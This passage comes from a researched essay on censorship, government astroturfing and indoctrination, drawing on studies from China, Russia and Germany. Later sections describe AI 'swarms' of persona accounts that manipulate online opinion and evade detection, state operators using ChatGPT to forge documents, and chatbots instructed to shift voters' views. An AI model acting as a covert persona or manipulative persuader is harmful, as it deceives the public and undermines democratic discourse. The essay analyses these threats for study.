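The newsletters had no noticeable effect on how much foreign news students read, but the quizzes increased it. Students who activated the tool began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, students given both access and encouragement read it for an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than those given access alone, even counting those who never activated the tool. That isn't much, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore wealth, the encouraged students read more than twice as much as usual.

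By the final survey, the encouraged students knew more about events that the Chinese media had ignored, and no less about events it had covered. The researchers paid students for accurate guesses about China's economic growth in 2017. The encouraged students expected 5.9%, compared with 6.8% among students who had not read foreign news. Their trust in the central government averaged about 5.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.4. They were also more likely to say that China's political system needed fundamental change and that living in a democracy was important. These last answers suggest that reading the news changed some of the students' preferences as well as their beliefs. But the encouraged students also overestimated American economic growth by more than other students did, so reading the news didn't make all their beliefs more accurate.

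On all these measures combined, the typical encouraged student moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile of everyone in the study, counting encouraged students who never used the tool. Among students who did use it, Chen and Yang estimate that around 45% of those who didn't already hold a more critical view came to hold it, taking the median across all the questions. They compare this with an estimate of 3 to 8% for Fox News's effect on American voters. The students who changed most had started out knowing the least or viewing the government most favourably. However, Chen and Yang urge caution about differences between subgroups, because they tested many subgroups and some students had less room to move on the survey's scales.

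The students don't seem to have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since those who received the newsletters and quizzes but couldn't open the websites gave much the same answers as students who received nothing. Fear doesn't seem to have distorted the answers much either. In a list experiment at the start of the study, 69.7% of students did not agree that they completely trusted the central government, compared with 68.9% when asked directly.

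The students' new opinions had little effect on their political behavior. They were no more likely to protest or vote in local elections. But about 35% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21% of the others, and some governments would be content to see their critics leave.

When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it at a discounted $4.50 a month. Including those who intended to buy a different tool, 52% were likely to keep their access. News wasn't the only reason to keep it, since nearly 21% of the students who had received access without encouragement also intended to do so, and they had read almost no foreign news.

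Students passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. They lived four to a room, and if one of them knew about a censored event, each roommate without access had about a 12% chance of learning about it from her. At that rate, three informed students, each with three such roommates, would inform about one other person between them, so news spread this way would soon die out. (The researchers did not measure how much students told friends elsewhere.) Some stories spread more widely. For example, among students given neither access nor encouragement, 56% could answer a question about the Panama Papers if none of their roommates had received both, and 78% could if one had. Chen and Yang suggest that informed students said little partly because they assumed everyone else already knew, while the others didn't know what to ask.

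### Why so few students looked

Fear of punishment seems a poor explanation for the students' lack of interest. They knew that the service recorded their browsing, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it to look at pornography at least once. Students who expected to be arrested for reading a newspaper would also be unlikely to do it for $2.50. If the students had simply never heard of the foreign outlets, the newsletters should have made a bigger difference.

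Chen and Yang think students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. A student who expects to learn nothing new from a foreign newspaper won't read it, so she won't discover that she was wrong. The quizzes gave students a reason to read foreign news, and afterwards they trusted foreign outlets more and were willing to pay about a third more for an uncensored internet. They may also have kept reading out of habit, which the experiment was not designed to rule out.

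The researchers then simulated what share of students would know about the Panama Papers. Giving everybody free access would raise the share by only 3 points, to about 68%. Adding the encouragement for everybody would raise it to 98%, and it would stay above 90% even if students later had to pay for access. While demand is this weak, the government loses almost nothing by leaving gaps in the firewall. Foreign governments that subsidise access without giving people a reason to use it should expect little effect.

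Taking the firewall down could still be risky for the government, because foreign newspapers could then advertise to Chinese readers and create the demand that is now missing. Growing up behind the firewall may also reduce demand. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang says that this generation of students has only known a blocked internet, and that many Chinese people feel the alternative available to them suits their needs perfectly well.

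The students came mostly from an elite university, and the data are about ten years old. The government would also presumably respond if it saw the whole country reading the New York Times. A newer field experiment in China, Fisman, Li and Miao's *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026), studies online persuasion, not what happens when people get past censorship.

Even so, Chen and Yang's results are evidence against the idea that censorship could fix people's values in place. These students had grown up with censorship, and within 18 months a few minutes of reading a week had changed what they thought of their government and of democracy. Censorship had protected their earlier opinions with very little effort from the government, but it hadn't made them durable. A regime that relied on it would have to keep its citizens uninterested in what it censored for as long as it wanted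 to rule.

### When censorship backfires

Censorship itself sometimes makes people interested in blocked information. On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. The number of people posting from mainland China fell by almost half, but everyone who continued needed a VPN. In a single day, one VPN rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. By a rough estimate, 8 to 16 million people got around the firewall to keep using Instagram.

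As Chen and Yang note, many of these people then visited other blocked websites for the first time. The number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped more than sixfold. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, and one wrote about joining because of Justin Bieber. But within a day or so they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages also surged, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

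These users wanted to keep a service they used every day and were not necessarily angry about censorship. The software that restored the service also unlocked everything else that was blocked. A government could avoid much of this by blocking things gradually or by first making sure that people had a good substitute, but it has less control over when a crisis happens. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) argues that people follow the news more closely during a crisis and may then come across unrelated, sensitive political information.

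Censorship can also make people angry when they catch the state lying. In 1989, East German state news falsified or ignored stories about the crisis caused by people leaving the country, while West German television reported them. Some parts of East Germany could not receive these broadcasts. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, combined 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys with daily records of West German news coverage to compare how people with and without western television reacted as the coverage changed. Those who could check state news against another source strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship. The ratings are of the media, not the government, so they don't show how much this disapproval contributed to the revolution that autumn.

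In 2009, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who watched Western television had become more supportive of the regime, which Chen and Yang cite as a notable exception to their own results. Chen and Yang also mention an experiment by Haifeng Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh in which Chinese readers of selected foreign articles about other countries came to view China more favourably, at least in the short run. Foreign media can entertain people, or show them that other countries have problems too. In 1989, though, it told East Germans about events that their own news was hiding.

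## What do fake posts and fake supporters achieve?

A government that deletes posts can also write its own. Chinese internet users have long accused one another of belonging to the "fifty-cent party", whose members supposedly pose as ordinary citizens and earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) for each pro-government comment.

A government might use this kind of astroturfing to persuade readers, distract them, or make critics feel alone. If the goal is persuasion, we would expect the posts to argue. Posts about something else would work better as a distraction, especially if they appear just as trouble starts. To make critics feel alone, the posts only need to make loyal citizens look numerous. Of these three goals, only persuasion aims directly at producing the willing subjects that MacAskill describes.

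### Who writes the posts

For years, most accounts of the fifty-cent party relied on anecdotes and rumours. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) instead used emails that an anonymous blogger had published in December 2014. The emails covered two years at the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi Province. People who had written fake posts sent copies to the office to claim credit, and the researchers recovered 43,757 posts from these emails.

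Government employees wrote almost all of the posts. More than 200 offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, supplied 99.3% of them, and the propaganda office wrote about a fifth. The researchers found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, or any extra pay. They guess that posting was part of the job or counted in performance reviews. They looked for signs of automation and concluded that people had written all of the posts.

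To find similar accounts in other places, they needed a method that ignored what the posts said, because they wanted to study that content. They selected accounts that had no more than ten followers and had commented on or forwarded something from the local government's page on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They did this in 100 counties, chosen at random from the 1,338 whose governments had a Weibo page.

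To check the results, the researchers posed as ordinary users and sent private messages that praised a comment and asked whether its author had any experience of "public opinion guidance", the official name for this work. Of the suspects who answered, 59% said yes. So did 57% of the people already exposed by the leaked emails, but only 19% of a random sample of other users. This suggests that most of the suspects were writing for the government, but only 6.5% of people replied, and the researchers kept the sample sizes secret to protect respondents.

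### Where the figure of 448 million comes from

King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricated 448 million posts in 2013. They reached this number by scaling up from Zhanggong:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from a single year. They also reveal 202 accounts that fit the two rules, but a search of Weibo found 1,031 such accounts in the district, about five times as many. Multiplying the posts by the same factor gives about 154,000.
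2. That is 0.53 posts for each internet user in the district. At the same rate, Jiangxi as a whole would produce 10.65 million.
3. The researchers divide this by the number of internet users in Jiangxi and multiply by the 618 million in China, which gives 448 million.

The last two steps contain a mistake. At 0.53 posts per user, 618 million users would produce about 328 million posts. The calculation gives a higher total because it uses about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi in the second step but only 14.7 million in the third. Using either figure throughout gives 328 million.

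A larger uncertainty is whether Zhanggong is typical. It was part of the territory where Mao Zedong and other Communist leaders set up a government in 1931, so its officials may be unusually keen to post patriotic messages. The researchers give no margin of error, and "hundreds of millions" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

About half the posts went on government websites. By the researchers' figures, the other 212 million were among some 80 billion posts on commercial platforms, or about one in 380. (The article's figure of one in 178, which the Harvard Gazette's *Behind China's viral curtain* repeats, seems to include the posts on government sites.) Someone reading Weibo on an ordinary day would hardly have noticed the fake posts, but the government did not spread them evenly over the year.

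### Cheering instead of arguing

The researchers read a random sample of 200 leaked posts and found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimate that about 80% of the whole archive was what they call cheerleading, such as thanks to revolutionary martyrs, inspirational slogans or "I love China". Another 14% praised officials and policies, or made polite suggestions, without disputing anyone's views.

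Because employees might have reported only their blandest work to the propaganda office, the researchers downloaded everything that 498 of the exposed Weibo accounts had published, nearly 168,000 posts. Cheerleading made up 51% of these posts, a smaller share than in the reported work, and factual announcements and mild praise accounted for most of the difference. Only 6% of the posts contained arguments. In the 100 other counties, 64% of posts were cheerleading, 4% contained arguments and 4% contained taunts against foreigners.

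The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 of the archived posts appeared around Tomb Sweeping Day in April 2013, a holiday for honouring the dead, when some people remember those who died in the Tiananmen crackdown. When riots broke out that summer in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, Zhanggong's officials reported to the city government the same evening that they had created hundreds of posts about local economic development and Xi Jinping's "China Dream". The office's emails included an instruction to staff to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events".

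King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might bring them together, the same events that Chinese censors work hardest to hide. They argue that changing the subject ends an argument better than answering it. Distraction explains the Shanshan burst well, but it explains some of the others less well because they coincided with party meetings or the anniversary of a subsidy, when any propaganda office would be busy. The researchers also mention that other bodies, such as the Communist Youth League, may run their own operations with different content.

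It is unknown whether the posts distracted anyone. King told the Harvard Gazette that the activity probably has a big effect, but the study has no data on readers. The study does show that an enormous astroturfing operation made very little effort to win arguments.

### Making dissenters feel alone

Cheerful posts can still discourage people from protesting, even if they change nobody's private views. In Kuran's example of ten people, one protester eventually brought out eight others. If ten fake loyalists join the conversation, the first protester appears to be only 5% of the group. The second, who needs to see 10% of people protesting, then stays at home, and so does everybody after her.

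This works only if people judge the mood of the country by what they read online, and only if they take the fakes for real citizens. Open propaganda needs neither condition. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that Chinese college students with more exposure to ideological and political education were no more satisfied with the system of government. But they were more likely to think the regime was good at keeping control, and less willing to take part in dissent. A student can find the classes ridiculous and still notice that the government is able to make everyone attend them. (Nobody assigned the students to different amounts of propaganda at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.)

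Secret posts cannot show strength in this way, because readers don't know that the government wrote them. King and colleagues use the same reasoning to reject the idea that the posts are meant to warn people that the state is watching. But secret posts can mislead people about what their neighbours think. An experiment in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (Huang and Cruz, 2022) suggests that propaganda can control dissent better by targeting how people perceive others than by targeting their own views. Someone who doesn't believe the evening news may still stay away from a protest because he assumes that everyone else believes it.

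Fake supporters could also win a regime some real ones if some people sincerely support it because it looks popular, as seems to be true of Putin. But these people may stop supporting it once they realize it is less popular than they thought.

### What troll campaigns have achieved

The best-known study of a troll campaign's effects looked at a foreign campaign, in which the Russian Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 US presidential election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared how much of this material people could have seen with changes in their survey answers, and found no measurable effect on their attitudes or voting. One reason may be that the campaign reached so few people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1% of users saw 70% of the content. They add that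 the campaign also aimed to spread doubt and distrust, so it may have had effects that a survey of opinions on candidates would miss.

There is also evidence of distraction inside Russia, where the political scientist Anton Sobolev found that pro-government trolls were better at steering online discussions away from politics than at promoting the government's agenda. Denis Stukal and colleagues (2022) found that pro-government bots (accounts run by software) on Russian Twitter reacted more strongly to opposition activity online than to street protests. The fake posts in Zhanggong, by contrast, seem to have been a response to the risk that crowds would gather.

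The American result is weak evidence about what a government could do at home. Russian trolls in 2016 had to compete with American newspapers, politicians and celebrities for attention, and they couldn't delete replies. A government that controls the platforms can remove critics' posts while adding its own, which changes the visible balance much faster than adding posts alone. Suppose a discussion has 60 critical posts and 40 loyal ones. Adding 40 fakes reduces the critics' share from 60% to 43%, and also deleting half of the critical posts reduces it to 27%. But none of these studies measured how much such a combined campaign changes what people believe or do.

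### What AI changes

More than 200 offices in Zhanggong took nearly two years to write 43,757 posts. A language model could produce that many in a day, with much more variety. But the Russian trolls had trouble getting people to read their posts, and producing more text would not by itself solve that problem.

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science*, expect AI to help with that too. They describe "swarms" of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. Such accounts would need little supervision and could operate on several platforms at once. Older botnets were easier to catch because their accounts posted similar things at similar times. A swarm's accounts could each have their own slang and habits, and spend months posing as ordinary members of a community while gradually changing what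 it talks about.

Some of what the article describes has already happened. Deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or recordings, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In some studies, people have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. The rest is a forecast, and the article calls its account of the harms conditional. It predicts that swarms could create the illusion that most people agree, and could harass journalists and dissidents until they leave public life. It also suggests that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where protest movements often begin. In Kuran's terms, they could stop the first protester from prompting a second to join.

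In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described documents showing that the Chinese company GoLaxy had at least planned a system for profiling individuals and influencing them with realistic AI personas. They linked the company's work to Hong Kong and Taiwan, and said it had compiled profiles of members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied their account. Even if the documents are accurate, a company's description of its own product is poor evidence that the product changes anyone's mind.

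There is better evidence of how propagandists use AI in practice, because AI companies can see some of what their customers ask for. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. In one, Russians tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they set up a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Russians also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

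Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes one of the hoaxes. The operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake email from the education authority in Lima, asking them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI rated the campaign five on a six-point impact scale, higher than any other it had disrupted. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and they sometimes took credit in them for events they had nothing to do with.

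The Iranian campaign tried two methods at once, so their results can be compared. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the US and Iran in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles four and the comments two. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has seen the same pattern across 30 campaigns in two and a half years. Those that got into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

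So far, these campaigns have had more success with a few convincing forgeries than with large numbers of fake supporters. Even a post that gets attention may not persuade people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but doubts remain about whether they affect public opinion.

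OpenAI can report only on the users it catches, so a state with its own models could run a domestic campaign that never appears in these reports. In one case that did come to light, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help with status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes the company's description of an effort to suppress dissent that was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". This suggests that AI had not yet made this kind of work inexpensive.

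### When people expect fakes

Schroeder and colleagues expect that once people realise machines may have written much of what they read online, they will trust platforms and one another less, and mistake some real people for bots. Users in China were making a similar mistake before language models. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people other users had accused of belonging to the fifty-cent party. About 65% of these posts were argumentative or taunted foreigners, compared with 8% of the suspected government posts from the 100 counties. The few accused people the researchers could identify included a comedian, a lawyer and a well-known economist, none of whom was likely to be a secret government commentator. Users looked for people who argued, so they suspected some sincere supporters and probably overlooked the officials who wrote "I love China".

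This hurts the regime, because sincere supporters don't impress readers who assume that the government pays them. In the discussion with 60 critical posts and 40 loyal ones, a reader who believes that half of the loyal posts are fake will put the critics' true share at 75% instead of 60%. If fewer are fake, the government has made itself look less popular than it is.

But general distrust also hurts dissenters. If a reader can't tell how many posts on either side are fake, she can't learn from them that others share her complaints. A government has other ways to look strong, such as police on the streets and the compulsory classes in Huang's study, but critics who have never met have few other ways to find one another. Schroeder and colleagues note that some propagandists may even welcome exposure, because the resulting confusion can help them as much as a successful deception. People may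 move to private groups, where they know who is speaking, but complaints made there reach fewer strangers.

It is still hard to fool people at a protest with a fake crowd, but people in other cities depend on pictures. Kuran's explanation of the uprising in Tunisia relies partly on a video that viewers accepted as real. A government could now claim that AI made such a video. Even people who distrust the government might then wait for confirmation, and in a threshold model, an early delay can be enough to keep anyone from joining the first protester.

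## How long have past attempts to indoctrinate a population lasted?

Deleting posts and inventing supporters mostly change what people believe about the world and one another. Governments that want to change what people value usually start with children, whom they can keep in a classroom for years. Indoctrination here means systematically teaching one set of political values while keeping rival views out. Its effect is hard to measure when a regime teaches everyone the same thing, because there is no untaught group for comparison. The best studies compare similar people who happened to be taught differently because they lived on opposite sides of a border or were born in different years.

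### China's new textbooks

In 2001 the Chinese education ministry announced a new curriculum that would give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Provinces introduced the new high school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only for students entering high school, while students already enrolled kept the old books.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this staggered start to measure the new books' effect. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared changes between cohorts within each province, because students who had used the new books were younger and more often from richer provinces than those who had used the old ones. Suppose one province switched in 2008 and another in 2010. If trust in officials rose by 0.3 points between students who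 started in 2007 and those who started in 2008 in the first province, and by 0.1 in the second, where both groups used the old books, the researchers would attribute the extra 0.2 points to the new books.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and rated China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of letting ordinary people decide who governs. These shifts were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move about 4 to 8% of people past the midpoint of a scale. They began with the first year group to use the new books, and attitudes had not been drifting that way before.

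Other lessons failed. The books had no clear effect on national identity or on how students saw ethnic minorities. The government also wanted to encourage concern for the environment, but that fell, if anything. The students' political behaviour did not change measurably either. In a separate survey of the wider Chinese public, people who trusted local officials more were less likely to protest. If the extra trust from the textbooks had the same effect, it would reduce the share of people who attend a protest in a three-year period from about 3% to 2.5%. But people who trust officials may stay at home for other reasons.

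The evidence suggests that the students had not simply learned a new set of approved answers. Of those surveyed, 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or below out of 5, and cautious students reacted no differently from bold ones. Chen and Yang's list experiment with students in Beijing also found almost no lying. A bigger worry is that only 18.6% of students answered the survey. Cantoni and colleagues questioned 347 non-respondents in their dormitories, and most results pointed the same way, but the one about ordinary people's judgement did not hold up.

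The Communist Party approved both sets of books, so the study shows the effect of revising them, not of Chinese schooling as a whole. It also covers only a short time, because the students who make the comparison possible had left school at most about three years earlier. They were still living under the government that had taught them.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazis were in power for only twelve years, but they brought race into every school subject and made young people join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for traces of this indoctrination in national surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime's defeat. The study compared people born in different decades, leaving out anyone whose parents or grandparents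 were not German.

They classified as committed antisemites respondents who gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world. Among people born in other decades, 3.6% were committed antisemites. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, after adjusting for education and other differences. The 1930s group's average answer to a broader set of seven questions was also about 0.3 standard deviations more hostile.

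Some of this gap exists because Germans born later are generally less antisemitic. When the comparison includes only people born before 1950, the gap shrinks from 5.8 points to 3.9. About nine in ten of those born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites. There is no matching survey from 1945, so the study can't show how many of them had once been committed antisemites.

The ages don't fit the explanation perfectly. Someone born in 1939 was six when the war ended and had barely started school, while many people born in the 1920s spent their teenage years in the Hitler Youth. Yet men born in the 1920s were no more likely than usual to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of them volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. They show that fewer men of this generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity, and that women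 born in the 1920s were more likely than usual to be committed antisemites. This explanation is plausible, but comparing people by decade of birth cannot fully separate the effects of schooling from those of other experiences, such as bombing, defeat and occupation.

### East Germans after reunification

Germany's division comes closer to an experiment. The Allies drew the border for reasons unrelated to what Germans wanted from their government, the two sides had been about equally rich before the war, and from 1990 both lived under the western system. *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that 45 years of communism had left East Germans with lasting support for an active state, though the experience could have turned them against it.

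Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a survey that asked who should provide financial security for people who were unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or raising a family. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say it should be mostly or only the state. The large transfers that the poorer eastern states were receiving accounted for about a quarter of this gap. The researchers attribute the rest to communism.

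About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked the state may have been the most eager to leave. But their departure is unlikely to explain the whole gap in views between East and West, because the views of those who stayed changed after reunification. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Roughly two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood.

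At that rate, the gap would have closed 20 to 40 years after reunification, or one to two generations. But the change had slowed by 2017, when the survey repeated the questions. East and West Germans were still converging at a reasonable pace only on support for the unemployed. On support for the ill, the old and those needing care, the remaining gap would take roughly another 100 to 200 years to close. Young people born in the 1990s to East German parents had never lived under communism, but they were also more likely than the children of West Germans to want the state to support families and the old, apparently because their parents had passed on part of what the regime had taught them.

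### Why indoctrination did not save the Soviet bloc

Communist regimes set out to create a new "Socialist Man", so a lasting preference for state-funded pensions is a modest legacy. In *Communism's Shadow*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2017) examined more of the ideology in more countries, using worldwide surveys from the first two decades after communism. They found that people in formerly communist countries were less supportive of democracy and free markets than people elsewhere, and more supportive of state welfare. The average differences were at most about 0.4 standard deviations. They found no sign of greater support for equality between men and women, which was also part of communist ideology.

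People might have held such views because they had lived through communism or because their countries' economies were in ruins. In ZOiS's *Meet the Authors* (2018), an interview published by a Berlin research centre, Pop-Eleches points out that attitudes were much the same in countries whose economies collapsed after 1989 and in countries that did fairly well. This makes economic ruin a less likely cause. However, the comparison is less controlled than the German one, because these countries already had different histories before communism.

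Communist governments in Eastern Europe ran the schools and the official media for about forty years, and the Soviet government did so for about seventy. Communist rule had ended in all these countries by the end of 1991. If their citizens had become the willing subjects that MacAskill describes, we would expect many more to have come out to defend their rulers.

One explanation is that the indoctrination simply failed, but the surveys count against that, and so does what happened in Romania. Less than half a year after the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, the vast majority of Romanians voted for a thinly disguised successor to the Communist Party. Pop-Eleches, who grew up there, writes that this first taught him that communist ideology could outlast one of Eastern Europe's most discredited regimes, even without the threat of repression. (Voters may have had other reasons, such as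 the new party's head start in organising.)

A better explanation is that people can adopt a regime's values and still want to be rid of the regime. Several years later, even East Germans who had joined the demonstrations of 1989 and 1990 were more likely than West Germans to want the state to support the unemployed, the sick and the old. Someone who believes that the state should look after everybody has good reason to be angry with a state that does it badly. The communist regimes therefore changed some of their citizens' preferences but did not achieve the third step in the argument for lock-in, which is removing the threat to the regime.

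These governments also never completely controlled what people heard. Pop-Eleches and Tucker describe a Romanian childhood of propaganda and official songs during the day and foreign radio in the evening. And if Caplan is right that changes of leader caused most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union, better lessons for schoolchildren would not have done much to preserve the ideology unless they had also shaped the next leader.

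### What makes indoctrination work

Propaganda seems to work best on people who already partly believe it. In Germany around 1930, some places had better access to radio than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used these differences to measure the effect of broadcasts. While the democratic government controlled political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled the stations, and the effect reversed during the campaign for the last competitive election. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, reports that one month of Nazi control cancelled out the effect of the anti-Nazi broadcasts.

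Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that it worked best in places with a history of antisemitism and backfired in places with little.

The effect of Nazi schooling also varied with how antisemitic a place had been before Hitler. Voigtländer and Voth compared their surveys with votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. About a century later, just over 2% of people were committed antisemites in the third of districts where those parties had been weakest, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they had been strongest. The extra antisemitism of the generation born in the 1930s was also concentrated in places where these parties had done well. Parents may therefore be responsible for some of the antisemitism that appears to come from Nazi schooling.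 *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), an earlier paper on the same surveys, reports evidence that parents passed antisemitic attitudes on to their children.

They also checked whether this generation was more antisemitic in towns that once had more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person, and found no difference. They conclude by elimination that schools and youth organisations probably did most of the lasting damage. They could not test this directly, because schools and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere, leaving no unexposed towns to compare. The conclusion is still consistent with the radio study, which measured how people voted and behaved at the time, not what they believed fifty years later.

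Lessons also work poorly when daily life contradicts them. Communist governments preached equality between men and women, but family life and political leadership stayed traditional. Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that teenage years spent under communism made people more supportive of equality, while adult years spent under it made them less supportive. Tucker suggests that schools were one of the few places where the regimes practised the equality they preached. This fits Kuran's expectation that propaganda has less effect on things people experience directly. The Chinese textbooks are a partial exception to these patterns, since they changed students about equally whether or not their parents belonged to the Party and whether or not the students followed foreign media.

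The evidence that children are easier to indoctrinate than adults is mixed. The Nazi figures suggest that they are, since the children of the 1930s stand out from every other generation. But according to ZOiS, living under communism as an adult strongly shaped people's views of democracy, markets and welfare. In East Germany, too, the old had changed most. In 1997, the gap between East and West was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, who were at least fifteen when the country was divided. A government that lasts for decades can evidently influence people long after they leave school.

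Effects usually shrink once people can hear rival views again, but at very different speeds. The radio effect in Germany reversed within weeks, Chen and Yang's students changed their view of the government within 18 months, and East Germans still differ from West Germans after decades. The studies are too different for a strict comparison, but opinions about who should govern seem to change much faster than ideas about what people owe one another or whom to despise. If so, loyalty may fade first, even though it is what rulers most need from their citizens.

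### The trouble with studying fallen regimes

Apart from the Chinese textbook study, all the evidence on how long indoctrination lasts comes from regimes that had already fallen. These regimes are easier to study because people can speak more freely once a dictatorship is gone, and researchers can compare people it taught with people it never taught. But these studies measure how quickly the effects fade after the teaching stops, and a regime that stays in power can keep teaching.

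Suppose each year of propaganda moves opinion by 0.1 SD, and 10% of the accumulated shift fades each year whether or not the propaganda continues. If the propaganda stops, less than half the shift is left after seven years and about a tenth after 22, so a survey taken then would suggest that indoctrination doesn't last. If the propaganda continues, the shift grows until it levels off at 1 SD, where each year's loss equals each year's gain, and it stays there for as long as the propaganda lasts. Daily use of a chatbot could sustain an effect in the same way.

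These figures are invented, and they assume that the twentieth year of propaganda works as well as the first. People might instead get bored or cynical. The large gap among older East Germans suggests that effects build up over time, but older people also differed in other ways, including what they remembered of life before communism.

Looking only at fallen regimes could also make indoctrination seem weaker than it is. The regimes that did it best may still be in power and therefore missing from the data. North Korea, for example, is almost impossible to survey independently. This matters less for the Nazis, who fell because they lost a war, not because Germans stopped believing them. In both German cases, though, the next government taught people something different. More of the old beliefs would presumably have survived under a successor that shared the old regime's values.

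Nobody has observed a government that controlled all schooling and kept teaching the same thing. China began a curriculum reform in 1992, and in 2001 the ministry announced the next one, which produced the new textbooks. The Party has stayed in power throughout, but it has repeatedly changed what it wants students to learn. A government could control every classroom for a century and still end up with citizens whose values its founders would have rejected.

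Evidence from China also partly avoids the problem, because the regime there is still in power. Given the dates of the reform, most students in Chen and Yang's experiment must have used the new textbooks. Those textbooks had raised trust in officials, but reading foreign news lowered these students' trust in the central government only a few years after they left school.

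## How much can AI change people's minds, and for how long?

China's new politics textbooks moved students' attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD). In the autumn of 2026, one conversation with a chatbot moved American voters' views on universal basic income by 0.36 SD. The comparison favors the chatbot, because researchers questioned the voters straight after the conversation but surveyed the students years after their first lessons. Still, 0.36 SD is a large effect for a few minutes of typing. How useful it would be to a regime depends on how quickly it fades and whether people would choose to have the conversation.

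### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

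Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group did. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the difference was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among those who initially disagreed with the statement. These are points on the agreement scale, so they don't mean that 9% or 16% of people switched sides. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

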